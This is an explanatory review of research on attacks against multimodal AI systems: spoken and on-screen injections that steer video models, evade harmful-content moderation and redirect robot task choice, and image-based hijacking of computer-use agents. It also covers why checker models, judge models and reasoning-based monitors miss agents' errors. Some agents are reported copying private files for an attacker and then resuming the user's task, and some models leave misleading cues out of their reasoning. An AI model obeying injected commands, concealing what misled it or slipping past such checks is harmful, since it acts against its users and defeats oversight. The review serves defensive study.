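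Many of their questions come from MMA-Bench, a test that Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*. The test has 658 short clips, each with one visible object making one sound. One question is about what the clip shows and another is about what can be heard, with 49 possible answers. *WorldSense* (2025) is harder, with clips that average 141 seconds and multiple-choice questions that require both sight and sound. Chen and Ghadiyaram used 1,585 of them.

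### The success rate without an attack

The researchers also calculated a baseline attack success rate on the clean videos, where a model gives the attacker's answer only through an ordinary mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 67.13% of the clean WorldSense questions right. If its errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, each would get about 11% of its answers, which is close to the measured clean success rate of 10.03%. MMA-Bench has 49 possible answers, so the clean rate there is close to zero.

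Misleading speech did not steer Qwen2.5-Omni toward the attacker's answers on the sound questions in Music-AVQA, a set of questions about musical performances. The model gave those answers 18.60% of the time with the added speech and 18.83% of the time without it.

The table shows both rates for speech alone:

| Model | Visual questions: clean | Speech | Sound questions: clean | Speech | WorldSense: clean | Speech |
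|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.00% | 24.27% | 0.46% | 34.93% | 17.67% | 60.57% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 0.00% | 5.17% | 0.00% | 11.94% | 14.35% | 61.39% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.15% | 0.76% | 0.00% | 6.69% | 9.53% | 43.41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.00% | 0.15% | 0.00% | 1.67% | 10.03% | 32.18% |

Even the difference between the two rates can overstate the loss of accuracy. The attack's success rate against Gemini 3.1 Pro on WorldSense rose by 22 percentage points, but the model's accuracy fell by only 15. The other 7 points came from questions where the speech moved the model from one wrong answer to another. On questions about sound, Gemini 3.7 Flash's accuracy fell by 10.7 points while the attack's success rate rose by only 6.7, so the voice may also have drowned out some of the sounds.

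A low rate can mean that a model understands speech poorly, rather than that it resists misleading speech. Chen and Ghadiyaram give this explanation for PandaGPT, an older model that hardly changed its answers on WorldSense.

### A wrong object and a wrong answer

When the added speech named a wrong object on MMA-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro followed it in 0.15% of visual questions, or about one question in the whole set. When the speech stated a wrong answer option on WorldSense, the rate at which the model chose that option rose from 10.03% to 32.18%. The contrast between the two benchmarks is even larger for Gemini 3.7 Flash (Doshi, 2026), the newest model in the study.

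The two tests differ in more than the wording of the speech. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 97% of the clean visual questions correctly but 67% of the WorldSense questions, so it was probably much less confident in its answers on WorldSense. The results therefore don't establish that these models rely on the video when identifying an object but follow a voice that tells them the answer.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, show why this matters. They added suggestions to multiple-choice questions for text-only models and measured two quantities:

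*lead = log P(model's own answer) − log P(suggested answer), before the suggestion*

*push = lead before the suggestion − lead after it*

The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 90% and the suggested one 2%. The lead is the natural logarithm of 45, or 3.8, so a push of 2 does not change the answer. If the probabilities are 50% and 20%, the lead is 0.9 and the same push changes it. In the models that Yao and colleagues tested, the push varied by at most a factor of two or three between loosely and firmly held answers, while the lead grew much more. Misleading speech may therefore change very few of a model's answers to easy questions even when the model gives the suggestion considerable weight.

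Chen and Ghadiyaram found signs of this inside Qwen2.5-Omni. They measured the score of each answer option at a late layer for 113 WorldSense questions. In 105 of them, the speech had raised the score of the attacker's option relative to the other wrong options. This was also true of 27 of the 28 questions that the model answered correctly both with and without the speech.

The contrast between the tests also appears when the suggestion is typed into the prompt instead of spoken. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate was then 0.76% on visual questions and 46.56% on WorldSense, so the difference can't be mainly due to how the model combines a voice with a picture. Isolating the effect of the wording would require testing both kinds of suggestion on the same questions.

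### Binding, testimony or instructions

A model might give the attacker's answer for several reasons. It might attach the spoken word "horse" to the cat on screen, which would be a binding error. It might identify the cat but accept the spoken claim because it takes the voice for a knowledgeable narrator's. Or it might treat the speech as an instruction about how to answer, which is the source confusion that written instructions in images can cause.

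Binding is a plausible explanation for some of Qwen2.5-Omni's errors on MMA-Bench, because the speech names a kind of object and the video contains an object the model could attach that name to. It is a weaker explanation for the errors on WorldSense. In one experiment, the speech identified the wrong option only by its letter, which describes nothing in the video. This speech still had a success rate of 33.47% in misleading Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 13.47% for unrelated speech. Restating the option's content added only about 2 points. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the rates were 23.16% with the letter and 64.03% with the content, so the explanation may differ between the two models.

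*Hearing is Believing* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that binding is necessary. It tested models on maths problems, which have no scene to bind a voice to. Qwen2.5-Omni's score for susceptibility to a misleading suggestion was 3.23 when the suggestion was typed and 14.02 when it was spoken.

Trusting what a speaker says would not always be a mistake, since narrators usually describe what is on screen correctly and some WorldSense questions are about what people say. The results of Yao and colleagues suggest that models give some weight to who is speaking, because a professor's claim influenced their answers more than a claim from someone they had been told was unreliable. But mentioning an option without endorsing it had between half and all of the effect of the professor's claim, so part of the influence may come simply from the words being present.

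The evidence for instruction following is mixed. Hou, He and colleagues (2025) tested five audio models in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection*, and those better at following instructions tended to be easier to divert with added speech. Five models are too few to be strong evidence of a correlation. Chen and Ghadiyaram also tried a typed reminder telling Qwen2.5-Omni to distrust any directions in the video about how to answer. It lowered the attack's success rate on WorldSense only from 60.6% to 58.8%. If the model had been obeying the voice as though it were the user, the user's own reminder should arguably have helped more. But the model may not have recognized a plain statement of the answer as a direction.

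A model may also accept a false claim even when its internal states indicate that the claim is false. *Senses Wide Shut* (Nguyen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested models with typed questions that presupposed a false detail about a film clip, and let them answer that the detail was wrong. Qwen2.5-Omni rejected only 16.0% of the false visual details. Yet a simple classifier could tell whether the detail was false 86.0% of the time from the model's internal states, compared with 73.4% from the question's wording alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 94.0% of the false visual details, but it rejected so readily that it answered only half of the ordinary visual questions correctly. These results for typed claims may not hold for spoken ones.

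Chen and Ghadiyaram say that researchers still have to separate the roles of hearing the speech, combining it with the other inputs and following instructions. Their list leaves out the possibility that the model treats the speech as testimony, which is hard to distinguish from following instructions when the speech simply states an answer.

### When speech and text agree

The researchers also combined the speech with on-screen text that suggested the same wrong answer. These are the success rates on MMA-Bench:

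| Model | Question | Speech | On-screen text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Visual | 24.27% | 50.34% | 83.13% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Sound | 34.93% | 46.17% | 83.43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Visual | 2.43% | 5.80% | 9.27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Sound | 6.23% | 10.23% | 19.85% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Visual | 0.76% | 2.60% | 2.60% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Sound | 6.69% | 12.21% | 17.71% |
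| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Visual | 0.15% | 1.53% | 1.22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Sound | 1.67% | 2.60% | 5.65% |

For Qwen2.5-Omni on visual questions, the combined rate of 83% is higher than the sum of the two separate rates, 75%. Speech alone and text alone can have misled the model on at most 75% of the questions, and only if they never misled it on the same one. So on at least 8% of the questions, the two together must have misled it when neither did alone. We would expect this if the pushes add up, since two pushes that are too small to overcome the lead separately may be large enough together.

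Agreement between a voice and a caption is normally good evidence, because two independent sources seldom make the same mistake. Here one person had written both, so the sources were not independent. The model would need information beyond the agreement itself to detect this.

The two strongest models do not show this effect on visual questions. Adding speech to the text made no difference to Gemini 3.7 Flash, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered about two more questions correctly with both than with text alone. On questions about sound, combining speech and text was still the most effective attack on both models.

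When the speech and the text named different wrong objects, Qwen2.5-Omni gave the text's answer to 57.59% of the visual questions and the speech's answer to 20.51%. Chen and Ghadiyaram conclude that disagreement weakens the attack. Each wrong answer was less common than the shared wrong answer had been when the speech and text agreed, but the model's accuracy still fell by 56 points, almost as much as the 60 points it lost when they agreed. A person who heard "horse" while reading "dog" would have a reason to distrust both and look at the animal, but Qwen2.5-Omni seems to have made little use of the disagreement.

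### Harmful videos and robot tasks

If a platform used a model to screen uploads, the uploader would control the soundtrack. Chen and Ghadiyaram tested this case with videos from *MetaHarm* (Jo and Wojcieszak, 2025), a collection of YouTube videos that trained experts, crowdworkers and GPT-4-Turbo had labelled as harmful or harmless. Without added speech, Qwen2.5-Omni flagged 26.16% of the harmful videos. A few spoken words describing the video as safe lowered this to 20.41%, and a sentence that also told the model what verdict to give lowered it to 8.04%. On harmful still images shown as videos, that sentence lowered the rate from 35.56% to 13.51%.

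The spoken sentence removed about 70% of the model's correct flags. This proportional loss is more informative than the rates, because the model missed almost three-quarters of harmful videos even without the attack, and no platform could rely on it at that level. The sentence also made the model less likely to flag benign videos, so it seems to shift the model towards answering "harmless" in general rather than hide the harmful content specifically.

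The robot test used ten simulated tasks, such as opening a drawer, with 20 arrangements of the scene for each. Qwen2.5-Omni received two camera images and a spoken instruction, and had to choose the matching task from the list. The attacker's speech named a different task, and the genuine instruction stayed in place:

| Added to the input | Attacker's task | Correct task | Another task |
|---|---|---|---|
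| Nothing | 0 | 180 | 20 |
| An unrelated remark, with or without matching text | 0 | 180 | 20 |
| Misleading speech | 50 | 150 | 0 |
| Misleading speech and text | 140 | 41 | 19 |

The model chose the attacker's task in 25% of trials with speech alone and in 70% when matching text was also added to the front camera's image. The test did not include misleading text without speech, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from the text itself and how much from its agreement with the speech. The test ended when the model chose a task, so no robot moved.

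In this case, both the attacker and the user spoke commands, and the model had no sure way to determine which one to follow. Better binding would help only if it let the model match one of the voices to the person entitled to give orders, for example by recognizing the user's voice.

### Speech that listeners miss

Someone reviewing an attacked video might be expected to notice the extra voice. Sixteen people watched 30 videos, some with added speech at different volumes, and reported whether a voice seemed to have been added and how much of it they understood. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-Omni at the same volumes on 1,385 WorldSense questions:

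| Added speech | Noticed a voice | Understood at least some words | Model's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muted | – | – | 18.3% |
| Very quiet | 22.7% | 13.6% | 21.9% |
| Quiet | 34.8% | 8.7% | 25.1% |
| Moderate | 69.6% | 34.8% | 32.3% |
| Loud | 100% | 100% | 54.7% |

Quiet speech that most listeners missed still changed some of the model's answers, but the strong effects came with speech that was impossible to miss. At the very quiet level, the rise of 3.6 points corresponds to about 50 questions.

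The listener percentages are rough because there were only about 23 ratings at each volume. For the very quiet speech, the 95% interval for the share who noticed it is about 10% to 43%. The listeners and the model also had different videos, and a voice that is easy to hear over a quiet scene may be inaudible under music. But the listeners knew they were listening for an added voice, so an ordinary viewer would probably notice it less often.

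### Training on misleading speech

As a defence, Chen and Ghadiyaram fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni to name the original sound in 998 ten-second clips with misleading speech added. On WorldSense, this lowered the attack's success rate from 60.6% to 52.0% and raised accuracy under attack from 24.1% to 28.1%. The attack's success rate was 58.3% against a second copy trained on the same clips without the misleading speech. About 6 of the 9 points therefore came from training on the misleading speech, and the rest came from further training on sounds. The gap between the two copies was about the same when the team repeated the training with other random seeds.

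A model that resisted the attacker's answer did not always choose the correct one. The copy trained on clean clips gave the attacker's answer to 924 of the 1,585 questions. On 107 of those 924, the copy trained on attacked clips gave a different answer, choosing the correct option 59 times and another wrong option 48 times. This second copy was also about a percentage point less accurate on clean videos.

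The same group had achieved larger gains earlier, when the training and the test used the same kinds of question and mismatch. In that work, Chen, Chakka and colleagues trained the same model on clips with swapped soundtracks, and its accuracy on mismatched MMA-Bench clips rose from 58.7% to 94.4% for visual questions and from 25.2% to 79.8% for questions about sound. For WorldSense, the model had trained on short clips with a different voice and different wording, then answered multiple-choice questions about much longer videos. The 52.0% is therefore a fairer estimate of how the defence would do against an attack its designers had not seen.

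## Computer-use agents that click the wrong button

A computer-use agent operates ordinary programs by reading screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard. At each step, the agent's software sends the model a screenshot and the user's request. The model chooses an action, such as saving a document, finds the right button in the picture and replies with a command like click(450, 320). The software clicks 450 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 320 from the top, then takes another screenshot for the next step.

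Screen grounding, the step that turns "the Save button" into coordinates, is a binding problem because the model has to match a name to a location. Suppose a window lists ten files, each with an identical bin icon at the end of its row. To delete "draft", the model must work out which icon is in the same row as that name. It may recognize every name and icon correctly but still pick the icon one row down, causing the agent to delete the wrong file.

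Some wrong clicks come from poor aim rather than misbinding. Suppose the software shrinks a screenshot from 3,840 to 1,280 pixels wide for the model. An icon that was 40 pixels wide is now about 13, so a model that picks the right icon but aims 7 pixels to one side of its centre will miss. Where wrong clicks land could help separate the two causes. Poor aim should scatter clicks around the target, over blank space as well as other buttons, while misbinding should put them squarely on other plausible buttons.

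A click command doesn't show whether the agent has chosen the wrong button. The same click(450, 320) could save a file on one screen and delete it on another, so a security rule that allows saving and forbids deleting can't be enforced by checking the command alone.

### The visual confused deputy

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Confused Deputy*, argue that these errors are a security vulnerability as well as a sign of poor performance. The name comes from Norm Hardy, who in 1988 described a "confused deputy", a program that misuses its own authority on somebody else's behalf. In Hardy's example, a user told a compiler to write output to a billing file that the user had no right to change. The compiler did have that right, so it overwrote the file. A computer-use agent has similarly broad authority, since it can click anything on the user's screen.

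By Liu and colleagues' definition, an agent becomes a visual confused deputy when

*the element the model meant to click ≠ the element at those coordinates on the real screen*

One research team identifies three reasons a computer-use agent may click the wrong button. The model may misjudge where the button is. Someone may have altered the screenshot before it reached the model. Or the screen may change between the screenshot and the click, for example if a pop-up window puts its "Install" button where "Cancel" used to be. The team showed that altering a screenshot could redirect a click from a routine button to a restricted one, though the demonstration issued clicks directly, without a model.

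A wrong click can be a binding error by the model only if the model misjudged the target's location. If the screenshot is false or out of date, the model can locate every named item correctly in it and the agent will still click the wrong thing, so a more accurate model would not prevent the error. A separate program could capture the real display just before the click and compare the area around the target with the screenshot the model received. Keeping this second capture would also help investigators, because a log with only the false screenshot appears to show a correct click.

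### How often agents miss

Liu and colleagues write that 56.7% of agents' actions miss their intended target, citing *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025), but that study contains no such figure. *OSWorld-MCP* tested agents on 361 desktop tasks and measured how many they completed, how many steps they took and how well they chose between clicking and using other tools. The best single model, Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 43.3% of the tasks when allowed up to 50 steps. Subtracting this from 100% gives 56.7%, so the figure is almost certainly a rate of failed tasks. A later version of *OSWorld-MCP* raises the model's success rate to 45.0%, which would lower its failure rate to 55.0%.

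An agent's task failure rate can be very different from the rate at which its clicks miss. It may fail a task because it planned badly or ran out of steps, and it may miss a button, notice and still finish. Suppose a task takes 20 clicks, about Claude 4 Sonnet's average number of steps, and a single miss ruins it. A 4% miss rate would be enough to make the agent fail roughly 56.7% of such tasks, because the chance of getting all 20 clicks right would be 0.96^20, or about 0.44. If 56.7% of clicks missed, that chance would be about one in 19 million.

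The error affects the security argument. Liu and colleagues say that an attack with altered screenshots would be indistinguishable from routine mistakes, since most of the agent's clicks miss. If an agent normally hits its target, one redirected click could still pass for a mistake, but a series of wrong clicks on sensitive buttons should stand out.

The paper's other evidence comes from models of 2024 and 2025, none of which scored above 50% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating on-screen targets in professional software. More recent scores for whole tasks suggest that leading models now aim their clicks much better. The highest task score in the paper is 42.5% on OSWorld, a set of tasks in real desktop programs, where people score 72.4%. On a revised version of that test, Steel.dev's leaderboard for mid-2026 lists 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8, 82.0% for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro and 81.2% for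 Claude Sonnet 5. Since then, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has listed computer use among their largest improvements over the previous versions.

These scores measure task completion rather than grounding, because an agent can retry a missed click or use the keyboard instead. The revised test and the software around the models also make the new scores hard to compare with the old ones. But a model that missed most of its targets could hardly finish four out of five tasks.

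Small error rates matter in long tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, describes a harder test, OSWorld 2.0, with 108 long tasks that average about 27 checkpoints each. Even the best models score low on completing whole tasks. If an agent had an independent 97% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, it would pass all of them only 44% of the time. Even an average of one wrong click in a hundred could do harm, depending on which button the agent hit.

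### A check outside the agent

Asking the agent's own model to confirm a click is of limited use, since it may misread the screenshot the same way again. Liu and colleagues built a separate check that runs after the model chooses a click and before the software executes it. One part classifies the place the agent is about to click, and the other classifies the model's stated reason.

The image part cuts out a square of 100 by 100 pixels around the click and turns it into a vector, much as CLIP does with a picture. It then compares the vector with those of example buttons. Some examples are restricted, such as red "Delete All" buttons, and others are permitted, such as green "Save" buttons and grey "Cancel" buttons. The text part compares the stated reason with example sentences, such as "permanently delete all files from the system" and "save the current document to disk". Each part calculates

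*margin = highest similarity to a restricted example − highest similarity to a permitted example*

A positive margin means that the closest example is a restricted one. The check blocks the click if this is true of either part.

These invented cases show what each part can detect:

| Button at the click | Model's stated reason | Image part | Text part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red "Delete All" | "Saving the document" | Blocks | Allows |
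| Grey "Send" | "Sending stolen passwords" | Allows | Blocks |
| Grey "Send", but on the wrong email | "Sending the weekly report" | Allows | Allows |

In the first case, only the picture shows the danger, because the model has misjudged the location and its reason is sincere. The button in the second case looks the same as it would in any harmless email, so the danger is apparent only from the model's reason.

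The team tested the image part on 260 real screenshots from ScreenSpot-Pro, simulating one correct click and three wrong ones on each. It blocked about 648 of the 780 wrong clicks and 29 of the 260 correct ones. The paper summarizes this with the F1 score, which counts both kinds of mistake:

*F1 = 2 × wrong clicks blocked / (2 × wrong clicks blocked + correct clicks blocked + wrong clicks missed)*

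The result is 1,296 / (1,296 + 29 + 132), or 0.889. Also blocking clicks based on the text part caught 34 more wrong clicks without blocking any more correct ones, and raised F1 to 0.915. Requiring both parts to agree lowered F1 to 0.779.

A second test had 20 cases with grey buttons labelled "Send", "Confirm", "Open", "Submit" or "Run". Half were dangerous, but these could be identified only from the stated reason. The image part allowed all 20, so its F1 was 0. The text part classified every case correctly.

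### What the check would do in use

Three-quarters of the clicks in the ScreenSpot-Pro test were wrong, far more than a good agent would produce. If only 5% of an agent's clicks were wrong, then in 1,000 clicks the image part would block about 42 of the 50 wrong ones, but also about 106 of the 950 correct ones, and F1 would fall to 0.42. In a typical task of 20 clicks, it would block about two correct ones. The wrong clicks were also simulated. The paper mentions "random crops" when it explains the weakest results, so many of the wrong clicks may have landed on arbitrary parts of the screen. A real agent is more likely to hit a similar button nearby, which would be harder to detect.

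The perfect score for the text part also overstates its ability, because the dangerous reasons openly described crimes such as sending stolen keys. An agent that has misread the screen will usually give an innocent reason that accurately states its aim. The text part can catch an agent with a harmful aim, but when the aim is harmless, the stated reason gives little sign that the click is misplaced.

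A more basic limitation is that the check tests the button and the reason separately for danger and never compares them. If the model means to click "Reply" and hits "Reply All", the click may pass both tests, even though this mismatch fits the definition. In the team's 13 scenarios, based on an existing safety test, the check blocked all seven harmful clicks, but only one of them involved a mismatch, where the agent clicked "Install Now" instead of "Cancel". It blocked the other six because the button itself resembled the restricted examples, and it also blocked two of the six safe clicks.

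The examples need to suit the software the agent works in. When Liu and colleagues tested the check on one collection using example instructions from another, it blocked every safe instruction. More examples did not necessarily help. When they doubled the number of example sentences in the 13 scenarios, the check blocked three safe clicks instead of two.

The check evaluates one click at a time, so it misses harmful sequences of individually safe clicks. It also does not cover what the agent types, which matters more than any button when the agent is writing an email or a terminal command. The team did not test the check against deliberate attempts to fool it, such as a web page that gives a harmful button the colours of a safe one.

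The check has to get its picture directly from the display, because a crop from an altered screenshot would show the harmless button that the model had identified as its target. The model's stated reason for the click would be just as misleading. The check takes only about 14 milliseconds, so it adds little delay, but it does not handle a screen that changes before the click.

### Commands that include the name

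Some tasks don't need coordinates. Jia and colleagues gave agents 158 tools callable by name through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to other software. Installing an extension in the code editor VS Code takes at least four steps with the mouse and keyboard, but only one with a suitable tool. The command includes the extension's name, so a security rule or a person reading the log can check it without seeing the screen.

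The agents could use a tool or click at each step. With a limit of 15 steps, the tools raised OpenAI o3's success rate from 8.3% to 20.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 7.4% to 20.5%. Claude 4 Sonnet gained less, rising from 40.1% to 43.3% with a limit of 50 steps. Gemini's success rate rose from 6.3% to 24.9% on tasks for which human reviewers had found a useful tool and hardly changed on the rest.

The study doesn't show how much of this came from avoiding wrong clicks, because tools also make tasks shorter. Tools were useful for only 250 of the 361 tasks, so an agent would still have to click through many of the others. A named command can also contain a binding error, such as the wrong file name copied from the screen, but the error is visible in the command.

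### Commands from the page

An agent can also do harm when it clicks the button it intended to click. If it obeys a command on a web page as though the user had given it, the error is source confusion, and clicking more accurately would only help it carry out the attacker's command.

Anthropic publishes success rates for such prompt injections. SuperAlign, a vendor that writes about AI security, reports these figures from the company's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026:

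| Kind of agent | Extra safeguards | Attacker's attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use | Off | 1 | 17.8% |
| Computer use | Off | 200 | 78.6% |
| Computer use | On | 200 | 57.1% |
| Coding | Off | 200 | 0% |
| Coding | On | 200 | 0% |

The success rate of a single attempt is a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can achieve. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one would succeed 98% of the time in 20 attempts and almost always in 200. The observed rate of 78.6% therefore suggests that the agent resisted consistently in some test situations and was vulnerable in others.

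Newer models resist prompt injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against browser agents running Claude Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios. Anthropic had earlier reported attack success rates of 8.0% against Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser and 1.4% with improved safeguards. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. In September 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external test of this kind.

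Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The result also may not extend from browsers to the whole desktop. Attacks on Opus 4.6 never succeeded when it worked as a coding agent but often did when it operated a screen, so a model's resistance in one setting can be a poor guide to its resistance in another. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 reports separate tests for coding, computer use and browser use, which allows for this difference and may be intended to.

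Comparing developers is harder. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reviewed their disclosures in early 2026 and said only one had published its prompt-injection numbers. It noted that OpenAI's system card had no equivalent figures for repeated attacks.

The rates above don't separate commands the agent reads in an image from commands it receives as text. A browser agent may get both a screenshot and the text of the page, and a filter that works on one may miss commands in the other. An image can even influence an agent without containing a readable command. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, tested such images on five small open models in 600 cases. The models produced the attacker's text in 84.5% of cases and turned it into a valid action in 47.0%. In 20.3%, the agent made the change the attacker wanted, such as copying a private file or stopping a service. Sometimes it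 then went back and continued the user's task, so a completed task doesn't show that the agent did nothing else.

The rate of successful changes ranged from 0% to 55.8%, depending on the model. The model with the 0% rate still produced the attacker's text every time. It failed partly because it repeated actions and, with its poor screen grounding, clicked in the wrong places. A more skilful agent with the same weakness might have carried out the attack. The team did not test a leading closed model, and the images stopped working when they appeared elsewhere on the page.

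## Reviewing what a multimodal agent perceived and did

Suppose an agent's job is to pay a company's approved invoices. The screen lists one from Harlow as "approved" and one from Mercer as "disputed", but the agent attaches "approved" to the wrong row and pays Mercer. Its written reasoning is that Mercer's invoice is approved and should therefore be paid, which is valid but rests on a false premise. The action log records a click on the "Pay" button in Mercer's row, which matches that reasoning. A second model that checks the same screenshot may misread the same row, and a manager who gets the message "Pay Mercer's approved invoice?" has no reason to refuse.

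The parts of this record agree because they all come from one misreading, so their agreement is poor evidence that the payment was right. A reviewer needs evidence that doesn't depend on how the agent read the screen.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Someone who reads an agent's reasoning can catch bad logic, a plan that doesn't fit the task, or a harmful aim. A false premise is harder to catch unless the reasoning mentions what misled the model.

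Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, measured how often a model's reasoning mentions a cue that changed its answer. They asked models which of two boxed objects in a photograph was closer to the camera, and added a cue that favoured one answer, such as a typed hint or a thicker box around one object. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason mentioned these cues far more often than the others, which almost never did. But even the reasoning models mentioned visual cues less often than typed ones.

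In some of the reasoning, a model argued correctly for one answer and then abruptly gave the other. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that monitors could treat these switches as a warning sign. That could help when a model has perceived the scene correctly and something then changes its answer. It wouldn't help with the invoices, because an agent that misreads the row can still reason consistently from its mistake.

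Mentioning a cue is also no sign that a model has resisted it. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B for the colours of shapes in 50 scenes that it got right without any cue. They then added marks to the picture that endorsed a wrong colour, with or without a typed hint endorsing the same colour:

| Misleading cue | Gave the endorsed wrong colour | Did so without mentioning any cue |
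|---|---|---|
| Marks on the picture | 44 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Marks and typed hint | 49 of 50 | 6 of 50 |

A reviewer who counted only unmentioned cues would think the model had improved, even though it made more errors. The explanations focused on the typed hint, and 41 of the 49 wrong answers in the second row didn't mention the marks on the picture. Rahimiakbar and colleagues can't tell whether the model failed to notice the marks or noticed them and didn't report them.

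Newer models from the large developers varied a lot in small samples. GPT-6 Luna followed misleading cues on 19 of 22 questions about art style and visual similarity, and never mentioned the cues. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed misleading cues in 20 of 42 shape scenes and mentioned them every time.

Asking a model to disclose more does not reliably reduce its errors. Telling Qwen2.5-VL to describe its evidence and acknowledge any cues reduced unmentioned cues from 6 to 0 in 40 shape scenes, but the number of wrong answers stayed at 39. With the same instruction, the rate of wrong answers on recoloured photographs rose from 83% to 95%.

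There is also some doubt about how much the reasoning contributes to the answer. On 50 photographs with misleading cues, Qwen2.5-VL chose the right option 3 times when it continued from its own misled reasoning, and 30 times when the team substituted its reasoning from the same photographs without the cues. It was right 38 times when given only the answer from the run without cues, and once when given the reasoning from that run with the answer removed. The substituted reasoning seems to have helped mainly by naming an answer, though what remained after the answer was removed was mostly generic remarks, so this wasn't a fair test of detailed visual reasoning.

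### When the checker sees what the agent sees

A second model can look at the picture itself, so it might catch a false premise. Its value depends on how often it makes the agent's mistakes:

*steps that go wrong unnoticed = agent's error rate × share of those errors the checker misses*

The following numbers are illustrative:

| Checker | Agent's error rate | Errors missed | Wrong and unnoticed | Chance of at least one in 20 steps |
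|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the agent | 5% | 10% | 0.5% | 10% |
| Shares the agent's perception | 5% | 80% | 4% | 56% |

The checker's overall accuracy does not determine which row applies. A checker that misreads 5% of screens is 95% accurate whether or not it fails on the same screens as the agent. If its mistakes are independent of the agent's, it will misread about 5% of the screens that the agent misread. If both fail on the same screens, it will misread all of them.

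Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *From Seeing to Reporting*, provide a measured counterpart. They had three recent models click named targets in 260 screenshots, then compared each click with a second one, either from the same model or from a different one. The check missed an error if the second click landed close to the same wrong place. The columns for unnoticed errors below multiply the error rate by the share missed:

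| Model | Wrong clicks | Missed by same model | Wrong and unnoticed | Missed by another model | Wrong and unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 8.9% | 83% | 7.3% | 39% | 3.5% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 17.3% | 64% | 11.1% | 29% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 | 27.3% | 73% | 19.9% | 48% | 13.1% |

Asking the same model again therefore gives a result close to the pessimistic row of the illustration. A different model does better, but its errors are far from independent of the first model's, since two models with unrelated errors would rarely click the same wrong spot on a whole screen. The percentages are rough, especially for GPT-6.1, which made only 23 errors.

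Comparing GPT-6.1's clicks with Gemini's catches more wrong clicks than calling GPT-6.1 a second time, but it also interrupts more correct work. The comparison would have stopped 37 of the 260 clicks, of which 14 were wrong and 23 were right. A second call to GPT-6.1 would have stopped 11, of which 4 were wrong and 7 were right.

Giving the checker a different view can help even when the model stays the same. A second call of the same model caught 40% to 50% of the remaining errors when the original click and the second one both came from enlarged crops of the screen. But when models reviewed their own lists of on-screen elements using the same view, they kept true and false entries at nearly the same rate, and the review produced no net gain.

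Other measurements also show that models fail together. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) compared 17 VLMs on questions about pictures. Correctness on each question correlated at 0.67 between models from the same family and at 0.53 between models from different families. By one estimate, the 17 models carried about as much independent information as three. Some of this correlation must come from hard questions, and two models can both be wrong without giving the same answer.

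Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a stricter measure. They tested 71 models on written multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, so a stronger checker may make fewer errors without being more independent.

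Majority voting among models can't remove errors that most of them share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. These were text questions, so the numbers may not carry over to perception, but *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives examples in which three separately trained VLMs confidently gave the same wrong answer despite having different image encoders. Those examples were selected to illustrate the problem and don't show how common it is.

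### Models that judge a whole run

Developers also use models to judge whether an agent has finished its task. Kim and colleagues found that judge models overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they mark a wrong answer as right when they would have given the same answer. The effect was strongest for models from the same company as the judge.

In *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a model that judged an agent's runs from their screenshots wrongly passed 15.4% of failed runs on Android phones, 27.9% on desktop computers and 24.8% in scientific software. Gemini 3 Flash was both the judge and the agent, so shared perception may have contributed, but the study doesn't isolate its effect.

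VeriCUA, the team's alternative, can also read files, databases and settings after the agent finishes. It lowered the first two rates to 7.7% and 13.9%, partly because it gave no verdict on about a fifth of these runs and the study counted those as failures. Access to the underlying data was not enough by itself, since a program that a model wrote in advance to inspect that data still passed 16.9% and 25.9% of failed runs. Such a program may inspect the wrong data, whereas VeriCUA chooses each check based on what it has already found.

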